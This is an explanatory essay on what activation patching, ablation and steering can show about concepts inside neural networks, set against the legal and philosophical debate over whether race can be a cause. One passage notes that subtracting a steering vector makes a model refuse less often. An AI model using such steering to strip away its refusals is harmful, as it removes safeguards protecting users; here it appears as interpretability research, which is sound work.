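# What changing one concept inside a neural network can show when concepts are entangled

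## What it means to change one concept inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. A training procedure sets the numbers that govern those steps, called weights, and nobody decides what each one is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, therefore have to find out which properties of an input a network uses, such as the sentiment of a film review or the race of a loan applicant. They often do this by experiment. They look for the place inside the network that seems to carry the property, change it there, and see whether the output changes. If it does, they conclude that the network produced its original output because of that property.

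Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and set every internal quantity of a network with perfect precision, a level of control that researchers studying people or economies lack. This precision does not guarantee that the numbers they set correspond to one concept and no other. Many concepts are entangled, meaning that they occur together in the data, the network stores them in overlapping places, or one of them partly consists of others. Changing one then changes something else as well, so concluding that the model did something because of that concept requires extra support.

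### Activations, features and probes

An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one input. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, each layer adds its result to a running total, so the activation at a given layer is the encoded input plus everything earlier components have added. A list of *d* numbers is also a point in *d*-dimensional space, which is why researchers talk about directions and angles.

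A concept, here, is a property that a person can name. (Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, use the word more broadly, for any reusable unit of information, whether or not it has a natural human description.) A feature is a direction or subspace of the activations that researchers take to stand for a concept. Why a direction, and not a single neuron, which would be simpler? Because individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that have nothing to do with each other. Directions do better, and a popular working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, treats the activation as a weighted sum of them:

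$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the direction for concept *i* and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly the concept is present in input *x*, estimated by the dot product of the activation with the direction. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have found concepts that networks represent along curved surfaces or across several interacting subspaces. Their definition of a feature also requires it to be causally relevant to the concept. The looser wording, "take to stand for", leaves causal relevance open because the experiments are supposed to settle it.

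Researchers often find candidate directions with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept from activations. Given many activations with labels (noun or verb, positive or negative), a linear probe learns one weight for each number in the activation, and those weights define a direction. An accurate probe shows that the concept is readable at that layer, but later layers may not use that information, and the probe may have learned a different property that correlates with the labels. Testing whether the network uses the concept therefore requires an intervention.

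### Overwriting an activation partway through

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. Patching, ablation and steering all change the activation at a chosen point in a forward pass, then let the remaining layers compute as usual. Everything the network computed before that point stays the same.

Activation patching needs two inputs. Suppose a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". The researcher runs the France sentence and saves its activations, then runs the Italy sentence and replaces the activation at one layer and one word position with the saved one. If the model now outputs "Paris", the patched activation carried something that determines the answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the method is most informative when the inputs differ in a controlled way, as they do here, where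 only the country changes.

The usual measure of success compares three runs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes it as

$$\frac{g_{\text{patch}} - g_{\text{corr}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corr}}}$$

where *g* is some score for the behaviour, "clean" is the run that supplies the activation and "corr" (for "corrupted") is the run that receives it. Say the model's preference for Paris over Rome is 4 on the France sentence, −4 on the Italy sentence, and 2 after the patch. The recovery is then 6/8, or 0.75.

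A researcher can replace a whole layer, a single component or a single neuron. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats all of these as replacing a subspace. (A single neuron is a subspace that lies along one axis.) Replacing a subspace is useful for studying concepts because a researcher can swap the part of the activation that lies along a feature and leave the rest. Patching is called interchange intervention when the aim is to change the value of one named variable and nothing else, though a given patch may not achieve this.

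Ablation is cruder. The researcher sets a component or feature to zero, or to its average over many inputs, or to a value from a random input, and checks whether the behaviour survives. Steering adds something instead:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The vector *v* is a feature's direction, and the researcher picks the multiplier $\alpha$. A common way to compute *v* is to average the activations over each of two contrasting sets of inputs, then subtract the second average from the first. If the first set contains requests that a model refuses and the second contains requests that it answers, adding *v* makes the model refuse more often, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less often.

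### Causal models, the do-operator and modularity

"Because of this concept" is a causal claim. The standard way to make such claims exact is to use a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each variable that depends on others in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, first published in 2018, uses a gas grill as an example. The knob, the gas level and the flame range from 0 (off) to 3 (high), the meat ranges from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done), and every other variable is 1 for yes or 0 for no.

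- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

If someone connects the gas, turns the knob to 3, presses the igniter and puts the meat on, the gas level and the flame are both 3, and the meat comes out well done.

Intervening on the flame means fixing it from outside, regardless of the knob and the igniter. The entry's example is pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match. In the model, one replaces the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 and leaves the other equations alone. The gas level is still 3, and the meat comes out at 1, which means rare. The change spreads only downstream, to whatever depends on the flame.

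Judea Pearl, whose work on these models has been especially influential, writes such an operation as do(Flame = 1). The notation keeps setting a value apart from seeing it. A guest who sees a low flame can guess that somebody turned the knob down. The cook who has just made a low flame with kerosene learns nothing about the knob. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the general case: let *Z* cause both *X* and *Y*, while *X* has no effect on *Y*. Then

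$$P(Y \mid X = x) \neq P(Y) \quad \text{but} \quad P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = P(Y)$$

Observing *X* gives information about *Y* because *Z* causes both. Setting *X* removes *Z*'s influence on *X*, so the value of *X* no longer gives information about *Y*. Pearl defines the causal effect of *X* on *Y* as the distribution of *Y* when someone sets *X*.

All this assumes modularity, which means that one can remove a single equation while "keeping all other mechanisms undisturbed", as Pearl puts it. It must be possible to set each variable without directly setting the others. This can fail in ordinary ways. If some of the kerosene lands on the meat and burns there, the meat cooks by a second route, and its final state is no longer a measure of the flame's effect. The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock explicitly require that an intervention have no such side routes.

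Neural networks fit this scheme easily. Asiaee writes a small one as three equations, $H_1 = f_1(X)$, $H_2 = f_2(H_1)$ and $Y = f_3(H_2)$, where $X$ is the input, $H_1$ and $H_2$ are layers of activations, and $Y$ is the output. Setting a neuron to zero replaces its equation with a constant. Patching replaces an internal value during one forward pass. For neurons, modularity is automatic, because a program can overwrite one number in a list without changing the others.

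Geiger and colleagues note that features typically spread over overlapping sets of neurons, so replacing whole neurons cannot isolate one feature. They extend the theory to operations that edit part of what a group of neurons computes, and identify the families of these edits that behave like modular interventions on a new set of variables. The theory therefore allows for variables that represent concepts, but it doesn't establish whether "group" and "neighbourhood" can be set separately in a particular network. The ease of overwriting a single neuron doesn't establish this either.

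### Three kinds of entanglement

Two concepts may simply occur together in the data. In an example from Barez and colleagues, part of speech correlates with word frequency, so a probe trained to distinguish parts of speech can score well by detecting how common a word is. If researchers then ablate the probe's direction and the output changes, they may be wrong to conclude that the model relied on part of speech. Steering vectors made by subtracting averages carry the same risk, because the subtraction keeps every property on which the two sets of inputs differ, intended or not. The network may still represent the two concepts separately. The problem is in the researchers' examples, and in principle they can look for inputs in which the concepts vary independently, such as rare and common nouns and rare and common verbs.

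Better examples are no help when the directions themselves overlap. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to each other. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store far more features than that, so some of the directions have to lean towards one another. (For large language models this remains a hypothesis, though a well-supported one.) Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, worked out what the leaning costs. Take two features with directions $f_j$ and $f_k$ of length 1. Pushing the activation by an amount $\delta$ along $f_j$ also shifts the reading of feature *k*, by $\delta \langle f_j, f_k \rangle$, where the angle brackets denote the dot product. At right angles the product is 0 and nothing leaks. If it is 0.6, a full unit of one concept brings 0.6 of the other along with it. They then bounded the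 gap between the output after a perfectly isolated change and the output after the actual one. The part of the bound that comes from the intervention is proportional to

$$\delta^2 \sum_{k \neq j} \langle f_k, f_j \rangle^2$$

The sum runs over all the other features, so many small overlaps can do as much damage as one large one. Doubling the push quadruples the term.

The same researchers tried to reduce the overlap in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary (here 65,536 features), and penalised it during training for directions that were not close to perpendicular. The overlap was largest without the penalty, so training alone had not moved the features towards right angles. With the penalty, swapping one feature came closer to swapping only one concept.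 In a word problem about how many pages Mike writes in a year, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman and still got the right answer, 624. In a network without such treatment, a researcher who pushes along one direction often changes two concepts, and if they say the result happened "because of this concept", they attribute the whole effect to the one they had in mind.

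The hardest case is a concept that partly consists of others. Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* illustrates this with a hypothetical in which LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. LDL and HDL together make up total cholesterol, but they don't cause it. Total cholesterol counts as medium when LDL is high and HDL is low, or the reverse.

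| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Setting total cholesterol to medium gives a heart disease risk of 0.1 or 0.8, depending on how one does it. In the paper's imagined population, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, which puts the overall rate of heart disease at about 0.48. The same change in total cholesterol can therefore cut the risk to about a fifth of the overall rate or raise it by about two thirds. People who already have a medium level get heart disease at a rate of about 0.61, an average of the two risks weighted by how common each combination of HDL and LDL is among them. A randomised trial of one drug would produce a single number and would not reveal that another drug with the same effect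 on total cholesterol might produce a very different one.

Neither of the earlier remedies solves this problem. Total cholesterol cannot vary in any population while both of its constituents stay fixed, and storing the total in its own direction would not make it a separate thing in the world. Spirtes and Scheines describe a case where the ambiguity is harmless. If both routes to "medium" gave a probability of 0.3, the effect on heart disease would be determinate, though the ambiguity could still matter for other outcomes. The same situation can arise in a network. The sentiment of a restaurant review is partly made up of the reviewer's opinions of the food and the service, so "the model did it because of the sentiment" is incomplete until someone says which of these changed. Philosophers disagree about whether race is this kind of concept.

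### A network that scores loan files

An invented network, small enough to compute by hand, will serve as the running example. It scores loan files. Each file has two properties: *A* is the applicant's group (0 or 1) and *B* is the neighbourhood (0 or 1). The activation has just two numbers,

$$h = A \cdot a + B \cdot b, \qquad a = (1, 0), \quad b = (0.6, 0.8)$$

and the score is the dot product $w \cdot h$ with $w = (0, 1.25)$. Both directions have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6, so they overlap. The score ignores the first number in the activation and multiplies the second by 1.25. Changing *A* from 0 to 1 in these equations while *B* stays fixed therefore adds 1.25 × 0 = 0 to the score, and changing *B* while *A* stays fixed adds 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

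The two properties are also correlated among the applicants. *B* equals 1 for 80% of the people in group *A* = 1 and for 20% of the people in group *A* = 0. That gives four kinds of file:

| Group *A* | Neighbourhood *B* | Activation *h* | Score | Share of that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 80% |
| 0 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | (1.6, 0.8) | 1 | 80% |

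The example is thus built to have correlation in the data and overlapping directions. It leaves open why the two groups live where they do, and whether neighbourhood is only correlated with group membership or is part of what it means to belong to the group.

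## The dispute over whether race can be a cause

Statisticians, lawyers and philosophers have argued since the 1980s over versions of an old question about race: does a neighbourhood merely correlate with an applicant's group, or is it part of what belonging to the group means? They argue partly because courts have to decide when somebody lost a job because of race or sex. In a 2020 decision on sex discrimination, the US Supreme Court summed up its test as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (quoted in Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*). People disagree about whether race is a single thing that anybody could change.

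### Holland's rule

The usual starting point is a motto that the statistician Paul Holland published in 1986 and credited to himself and Donald Rubin: "no causation without manipulation". Holland defined causes through potential outcomes. Take a person *u* and a treatment that she might or might not get. Let $Y_t(u)$ be her result with the treatment and $Y_c(u)$ her result without it. The effect of the treatment on her is

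$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

A person either gets the treatment or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes for her. Researchers instead estimate an average effect by comparing groups, ideally formed at random. But the effect on her is defined only if there is a fact about how she would have done under the condition she did not experience.

Holland thought that this rules out attributes as causes. He compared three explanations of why a woman did well on an exam: her teacher coached her, she studied, and she is a woman. Coaching can be a cause because the teacher could have withheld it. Studying is a harder case, because stopping her from studying differs from her deciding not to. Being a woman cannot be a cause, in his view, because she would have to become a different unit for that attribute to change. The third explanation can only mean that women did better on the exam than men. Suk and Lyu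 (2026) note in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* that he later said the same of race.

He required only that a treatment be possible in principle, so a treatment still counts even if the experiment would be too expensive or too cruel to run.

### Four résumés for each job

The best-known experiment in this debate varied the names on résumés, not anyone's race. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago between July 2001 and May 2002. Most employers got four résumés, two stronger (a little more experience, fewer gaps, perhaps a certificate or a foreign language) and two weaker. The researchers randomly picked one of the stronger résumés and one of the weaker ones and gave both African-American-sounding names, such as Lakisha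 Washington or Jamal Jones. The other two got white-sounding names, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in the applicants' records cannot explain a gap in the replies.

Bertrand and Mullainathan searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for names that were much more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked 30 people per name, in public places in Chicago, to guess the race of someone with that name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many respondents did not hear them as African-American names. The researchers also considered signalling race through membership of a minority organisation, but decided against it because membership might convey more than race.

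The table gives the share of résumés that led an employer to ask for an interview.

| | Weaker résumés | Stronger résumés | All résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-sounding names | 8.50% | 10.79% | 9.65% |
| African-American-sounding names | 6.19% | 6.70% | 6.45% |

A White-sounding name increased callbacks by about 50%. An extra year of experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 percentage points, so the 3.2-point gap between the two groups of names matched the effect of roughly eight more years of experience. Most individual advertisements showed no difference, mainly because 83% of all advertisements produced no callbacks. About 8.4% of employers favoured the White-sounding names and about 3.5% favoured the others.

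The names conveyed social class as well as race. Of the girls with the White-sounding names, 91.7% had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 61.0% of the girls with the African-American-sounding names. That gap is wider than the one between all White and all African-American girls born in the state (83.9% and 70.2%). But Bertrand and Mullainathan had two reasons to doubt that employers were reacting only to class. First, within each racial group, names whose bearers had better-educated mothers did not get more callbacks. (The rank correlations, calculated separately for men's and women's names, ranged from −0.03 to −0.60, but with at most nine names in each set, none was statistically significant.) Second, a better address, which the researchers also assigned at random, helped African-American-sounding names no more than White-sounding ones.

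This defence treats class as separate from race and as a factor that might contaminate the measurement. Critics of the whole approach deny that the two are separate. Bertrand and Mullainathan wrote in a footnote that the effects are technically about how racial the names sound, and that they call them racial differences for ease of exposition.

### Impossible or incoherent

People who doubt that race is a cause often conflate two objections. The impossibility objection is that nobody can change a person's race. The incoherence objection is that "the same person with only their race different" describes nothing, because other traits partly make up race and cannot stay the same when race changes.

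Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, thinks the debate has concentrated on the wrong problem, the impossibility of changing a person's race. No researcher can change a driver's race at the moment an officer stops the car, but it is possible to change the race that other people perceive. In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and goes about New York to see how people treat a white man. Researchers do much the same on paper when they send out résumés and vary the applicant's apparent race. If impossibility were the only problem, these methods would solve it.

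Her own complaint is the incoherence objection, which rests on social constructivism about race. On this view, racial categories come from slavery, colonisation, immigration law, segregated housing and schools, and Jim Crow, which produced them over several centuries, rather than from biology, and institutions keep them going. Being Black in the United States then means having a certain position in this social system, and skin colour and names are only signs of that position. Mossé and colleagues illustrate the problem with changing race alone. Suppose someone changes a job applicant's race from Black to white but leaves "Jamal" as his name and Howard University, a historically Black institution, on his résumé. The same words would no longer mean the same thing to an employer.

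Holland's argument contains a bit of each complaint. He did not object to practical obstacles, but he said that a unit with a different attribute would be a different unit. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that the relevant test is whether race can vary independently of a person's other properties, not whether the person stays the same. If race can vary in this way, one can tell a cause from a mere sign without settling the question of identity. Settling that question doesn't help if race can't vary independently.

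The callback rates weakly suggest that a racial cue changes how employers read the rest of an application. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate by 2.29 percentage points under a White-sounding name and by 0.51 points under an African-American-sounding one. If each résumé counts as independent, the 1.78-point difference between those gains has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could easily have produced it. Employers who stopped reading at the name would also have produced this pattern.

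Even if the pattern is real, it would not establish incoherence, because a causal model can represent it as an ordinary interaction. In the gas grill described earlier, the igniter makes no difference unless gas is flowing, but that does not make the gas part of the igniter. Kohler-Hausmann needs the stronger claim that "a strong résumé" is not the same variable under the two names.

### Changing what the employer perceives

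In 2011, the legal scholar James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin, who shares credit for the motto with Holland, proposed studying the perception of race as the cause instead of race itself. The treatment is then applied to the decision-maker, such as an employer or a prosecutor. Experimenters can change what the decision-maker believes about an applicant's race without having to imagine a different life for the applicant. The treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the applicant's race, so anything settled before then can be held fixed.

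Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, write the quantity that researchers in this tradition want as

$$E[\,Y_i(D=b,\, X=x) - Y_i(D=w,\, X=x)\,]$$

In their example, a prosecutor reads the file of an arrested person *i*. *D* is the race that the prosecutor perceives, Black (*b*) or white (*w*). *X* is everything else in the file that bears on the decision, and *Y* is 1 if the prosecutor files charges and 0 if not. *E* denotes the average over many cases.

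Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection concerns the line between *D* and *X*. If believing that a man is Black also leads a prosecutor to form beliefs about his income or criminal record, those further beliefs are part of the treatment and should differ between the two versions of the file. A researcher who adjusts for them removes part of the effect. The claim that the prosecutor forms no such beliefs is about how people think and needs evidence, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find it implausible. In practice, researchers often adjust for as much as they can and call the remainder the effect of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that these researchers have decided, without saying so, which consequences of perceiving race count as discrimination, and that this is a judgement about fairness.

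The argument so far shows that the formula is ambiguous, but not that it is incoherent, because it has a value once someone states what belongs to *D* and what belongs to *X*. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that researchers can test for discrimination, as long as they state and defend a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment. They also make the stronger claim that perceptions of race and of other relevant features are "often co-constituted", meaning that each partly makes up the other. Where that holds, no line between *D* and *X* is the right one, and researchers can at best choose one and explain their choice.

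Weinberger has different reservations about Greiner and Rubin. He points out that one can interpret a gap in callbacks without knowing how many people sat on the hiring committee or when each of them noticed the name. He also argues that perception cannot simply replace race in a causal model. Suppose race affects hiring both because employers react to it directly and because earlier discrimination has kept some applicants from gaining qualifications. A model that contains only the current employer's perception of race omits the second route, because that perception has nothing to do with why an applicant lacks a degree.

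### Taking the bundle apart

The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) accept that race is a social construct and conclude that this makes experiments easier. They suggest that race is a "bundle of sticks", made up of many elements that can be changed separately. Nobody can change the whole bundle, but some elements are easier to change than others, and each study can work on one or a few of them.

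Suk and Lyu develop a similar proposal for school tests. About 27% more boys than girls correctly answered a question about basketball in the SAT, a college admissions exam. Suk and Lyu ask how a girl would have answered if her exposure to sport had been typical of boys. They prefer this to asking how she would have answered if she had been a boy, which they consider ambiguous and of little help to test-writers. A test-writer can act on the result by taking basketball out of the question.

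The approach gives each separate effect a clear meaning, but Weinberger objects that it does not explain why any of them is an effect of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names to change what the employer would infer about race, so a name served as a sign of race. Calling it a part of race leaves out why they chose those names. Sen and Wasow's metaphor does not explain how the sticks relate to the bundle, or what makes something a stick.

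A further difficulty is that sticks stay the same when someone pulls them out of a bundle. Constituents of a social category may not.

### Maths, Mass and modularity

That last point is the subject of an earlier paper by two of the critics. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, take on the best-known example in the field, graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments the gap disappeared, because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant. Judea Pearl represents this with three arrows: from sex to department, from department to admission, and from sex straight to admission. He identifies the last arrow with intentional discrimination. To measure it, one imagines everybody applying to the same department, say mathematics, and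 then compares the two settings of sex:

$$E[A \mid do(S=\text{female}, D=\text{maths})] - E[A \mid do(S=\text{male}, D=\text{maths})]$$

Here *S* is sex, *D* is now the department, and *A* is 1 for admission and 0 for rejection.

The calculation assumes modularity, which means that one can cut the link between sex and department and still have the same thing, sex, acting on admissions through the other arrow. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny this. In their view, part of being a man or a woman in our society is that people think of maths as a male subject and steer boys and girls accordingly. Pearl's diagram instead treats this as an effect of sex.

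They illustrate the difference with religion, where it is easier to see. Suppose a diagram has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" and another from "Catholic" to "believes in the resurrection". Modularity would allow someone to change "attends Sunday Mass" to "attends synagogue on Saturday" for every Catholic in the world, while "Catholic" kept its meaning and all its other effects. But a religion whose members all did that would be a different religion. Attending Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what makes Catholicism what it is, and a cause has to exist separately from its effects.

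Hu and Kohler-Hausmann anticipate the obvious reply that plenty of Catholics skip Mass, so one could easily tell an employer about a Catholic applicant, Clara, who has not been to church since she was six, and see what happens. They agree that such interventions are possible for one person, or even for many. But they deny that these isolate the effect of being Catholic from the effect of Mass, because Mass remains a Catholic practice whether or not Clara goes. In their view, researchers are interested in what happens to individuals only as evidence about how the categories work in general.

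This concession seems to matter more than they acknowledge. An employer who rejects Lakisha and interviews Emily has treated two files differently, whatever the category consists of. The argument from Catholicism counts against the further claim that the gap is the effect of race with everything else about race removed.

### Royals, forgeries and other signals

Kohler-Hausmann's 2019 article rejects the counterfactual model of discrimination outright. She argues that the word "discrimination", like "cruelty", both describes an act and condemns it. In her view, comparing outcomes cannot establish that an act is discriminatory. That requires an account of what the racial category is and a moral theory of what people in it are owed.

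Weinberger retells her example of a society of Royals and Non-Royals. Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and Non-Royals step off the pavement to let them pass. An anthropologist who concluded that capes cause people to step aside would have missed what matters. People step aside for Royals, and wearing a cape doesn't make someone a Royal. Weinberger grants this but still thinks the cape makes a good test. Dressing a Non-Royal in a cape and watching whether others make way would show whether people treat the two ranks differently on pavements, but not why the ranks exist or whether the custom is unjust.

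He generalises this into what he calls signal manipulation. Let *C* be the category, *S* a signal that reliably tracks it, and *Y* the outcome. An ordinary intervention would set *S* without regard to *C*, so *S* would carry no information about *C*. In a signal manipulation, the experimenter changes *S* from the value that goes with one category to the value it would have had if the category had been different. In the résumé study, *S* changes from a name that a Black applicant might well have to one she might have had if she were white. The resulting change in *Y* is the effect of *C* through *S*.

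Weinberger compares this to testing whether buyers pay for authenticity in art. A researcher can't turn a forgery into an original, but can list an original as a forgery and see how the bids change. The value of authenticity is also a social construct, yet buyers care whether the painting is authentic and treat the label only as evidence of that. He interprets a 2006 study of traffic stops by Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway the same way. The study compared the racial make-up of stops by day with that of stops at night, when the police can hardly see who is driving. Darkness blocks the signal of race without changing anything else about the drivers.

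Weinberger acknowledges that his method has limits. After the first televised debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in 2016, a group of academics restaged it with the sexes swapped, copying every word and gesture. Many in the audience liked the male "Clinton" less than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. The actor could smile less, since people read a man's smile differently, but they also read his voice, posture and jokes differently. If the list of things to adjust has no end, the causal question of how Clinton would have done as a man turns into the question of how people treat male and female politicians, which is no longer causal. Weinberger therefore expects a spectrum of cases, from a sheet of paper on which the name is the only clue to race to a face-to-face encounter in which race affects how everything is perceived. His method also does not separate race from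 class, because whoever chooses the signal has already decided where one ends and the other begins.

He also concedes that Kohler-Hausmann is right about one case, in which an employer fires a man for being married to a man. A woman married to a man would have kept the job, which suggests sex discrimination. A woman married to a woman would also have been fired, which suggests discrimination by sexual orientation. No experiment can settle which comparison is right, because that depends on whether sexual orientation is part of the social category of sex and on why the law prohibits sex discrimination.

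But he thinks we still need counterfactuals. Employers are usually allowed to reject an applicant out of plain dislike, so a law against racial discrimination has to distinguish that from rejecting them because of race. A claim of discrimination looks weak if the employer would have treated a white applicant the same way. Kohler-Hausmann would presumably answer that a moral account of race can draw the distinction, but it is hard to see how a judge could use such an account, without any comparison, to determine why this particular employer rejected the applicant.

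### The same dispute about body weight

Epidemiologists have had a similar argument about obesity. In 2008, Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that the question of whether obesity shortens life is too vague. People can reach the same body mass index (weight divided by the square of height) by exercising or by eating less, and these may have different effects on how long they live. Until somebody specifies the intervention, "the effect of obesity" could be any of several numbers. Total cholesterol has the same problem in Spirtes and Scheines's example. Weinberger thinks race often has it too, and that people call race impossible to manipulate because there are too many ways to manipulate it. One could change an applicant's appearance, what an interviewer believes, or whether the society has racial disparities at all, and each would be a different experiment with a different result.

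Pearl replied in 2018 that a causal effect can be defined even if nobody could carry out the intervention. To find the effect of obesity on mortality, for example, one sets obesity in a causal model and works out what happens to mortality. How a person might reach that weight is a separate matter, and any side effects of a diet are effects of the diet, not of obesity. He holds the same view about causes in general. According to Suk and Lyu, he accepts that the moon's gravity causes the tides, although nobody can move the moon.

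This answers the impossibility objection for anyone who accepts Pearl's account of causation, but it is a weaker answer to Hernán and Taubman's worry. Body mass index doesn't distinguish fat from muscle, so setting it to 25 doesn't specify how much of each a person has, which matters if the two affect health differently.

Pearl's reply fails against the incoherence objection because it relies on replacing one equation and keeping the rest, which the critics say is impossible. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this to asking how a water molecule would behave with one hydrogen atom removed. One can remove the atom, but what remains is no longer water, and its behaviour does not show how water behaves.

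### The incoherence objection in general form

Mossé and colleagues set out the incoherence objection as a numbered argument about race. Little in it depends on race, and it can be put in terms of any concept *C* and any outcome *Y*:

1. *Y* happened because of *C* only if *C* caused *Y*.
2. *C* is a cause in a causal model only if it is possible, at least in principle, to set *C* without directly setting any other variable in the model.
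3. The model also contains constituents of *C*, that is, variables that partly make *C* what it is.
4. It is impossible to set *C* without directly setting at least one of these constituents.
5. Therefore the model cannot show that *Y* happened because of *C*.

Premise 3 requires more than correlation. A trait that only correlates with *C*, or that *C* causes, could in principle stay the same while *C* changes, which would make premise 4 false. Premise 3 also assumes that *C* and its constituents belong in a single model. Mossé and colleagues reject this assumption because they treat *C* as a higher-level summary of its constituents.

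## Whether the objection about race applies to concepts in networks

The incoherence objection defeats causal claims about concepts in networks only if its premises hold there too. Mossé and colleagues discuss job applicants, not neural networks, so applying their premises to activations is an extrapolation, and the small networks that illustrate it below are invented. The mathematics carries over more easily. Their paper and the one by Geiger and colleagues both use the theory of causal abstraction, and Thomas Icard co-wrote both.

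The objection's first premise is that an outcome happened because of a concept only if the concept caused it. Some philosophers doubt this for social categories. They say that if a girl called Oona may not watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child", the norms attached to childhood explain this, not anything about Oona. Mossé and colleagues reply that the sentence covers two causal questions. One is whether Oona could watch if she were an adult, and the other is whether she could watch if childhood came with different norms. Both questions have counterparts in a network. Changing an activation during one run is like making Oona an adult, and changing what counts as formal for the network, say by retraining it, is like changing the norms. Activation patching tests only the effect of the first kind of change, but that effect is still causal, so the premise still holds.

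### Setting a value is the easy part

The objection next requires that one can set the concept at all, and that one can do so without directly setting anything else in the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causation and manipulability draws a similar distinction. For some supposed causes, nobody has a clear idea of what changing them would involve. The entry's example is a variable with the values lizard, kitten and raven, where turning a raven into a lizard makes no sense as a change in one animal. Other supposed causes can change in several ways, with different results.

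Activations meet the requirement that a researcher be able to set them. Holland's difficulty was that nobody can observe both of a person's potential outcomes. In a network, the equivalent of the person is a single run on a single input. The researcher can repeat that run exactly, with and without the change, observe both outcomes, and subtract one from the other.

But setting a variable and seeing the output change shows little by itself. The encyclopedia entry considers an equation in which *X* records whether an animal is a kitten or a lizard and *Y* records whether it is warm-blooded. Setting *X* changes *Y*, so if causation required only setting a variable in an equation, being a kitten would cause warm blood. Some philosophers accept that result. Others want a coherent account of the change before they call it a cause. A network is a long list of equations that a computer will evaluate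 for any values, including random ones, so it is easy for a researcher to set something and see the output change. The researcher's description of the new numbers, such as "the text is now formal and nothing else about it has changed", can still be false.

In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong interprets Holland's rule as excluding attributes because changing one also changes other characteristics of the person. On this reading, Holland used "manipulable" to mean "manipulable unambiguously". Overwriting an activation does not by itself meet that standard.

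### Formality and contractions

The remaining premises say that the model contains constituents of the concept, and that one cannot set the concept without setting at least one of them. The formality of a text is a convenient test case. A writer who replaces "do not" with "don't" has made the text less formal already. Nobody has to wait for an effect, because avoiding contractions is part of what being formal consists of. To keep the arithmetic simple, let *K* be 1 if a text avoids contractions and 0 if not, let *S* be 1 if it avoids slang and 0 if not, and define formality as

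$$F = K + S$$

Real formality has many more constituents, and people would argue about the list.

In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward gives a test, independent fixability, for whether variables are distinct enough to stand in causal relations. Variables pass if one can set each to any value it can take on its own while setting all the others to any values they can take. A combination counts as possible even if the laws of cause and effect would never produce it, but not if logic, mathematics or the meanings of the words rule it out. In Woodward's example, saying "hello" and saying "hello" loudly fail the test. One cannot do the second without doing the first, so neither causes the other. Formality and contractions also fail, because *F* = 2 together with *K* = 0 contradicts the definition of *F*.

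Being a part of something is not enough to fail the test. Woodward's main example is the nerve cell, whose membrane contains channels that let charged particles through. The voltage across the whole membrane affects how well the channels conduct, which looks suspiciously like a whole acting on its own parts. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's experiments used a device called a voltage clamp, which holds the voltage at a chosen level whatever the channels do. Other interventions change the channels while the clamp holds the voltage steady. Every combination is available, so the voltage can be a cause of what the channels do. (The clamp is a fair picture of what patching does to an activation.)

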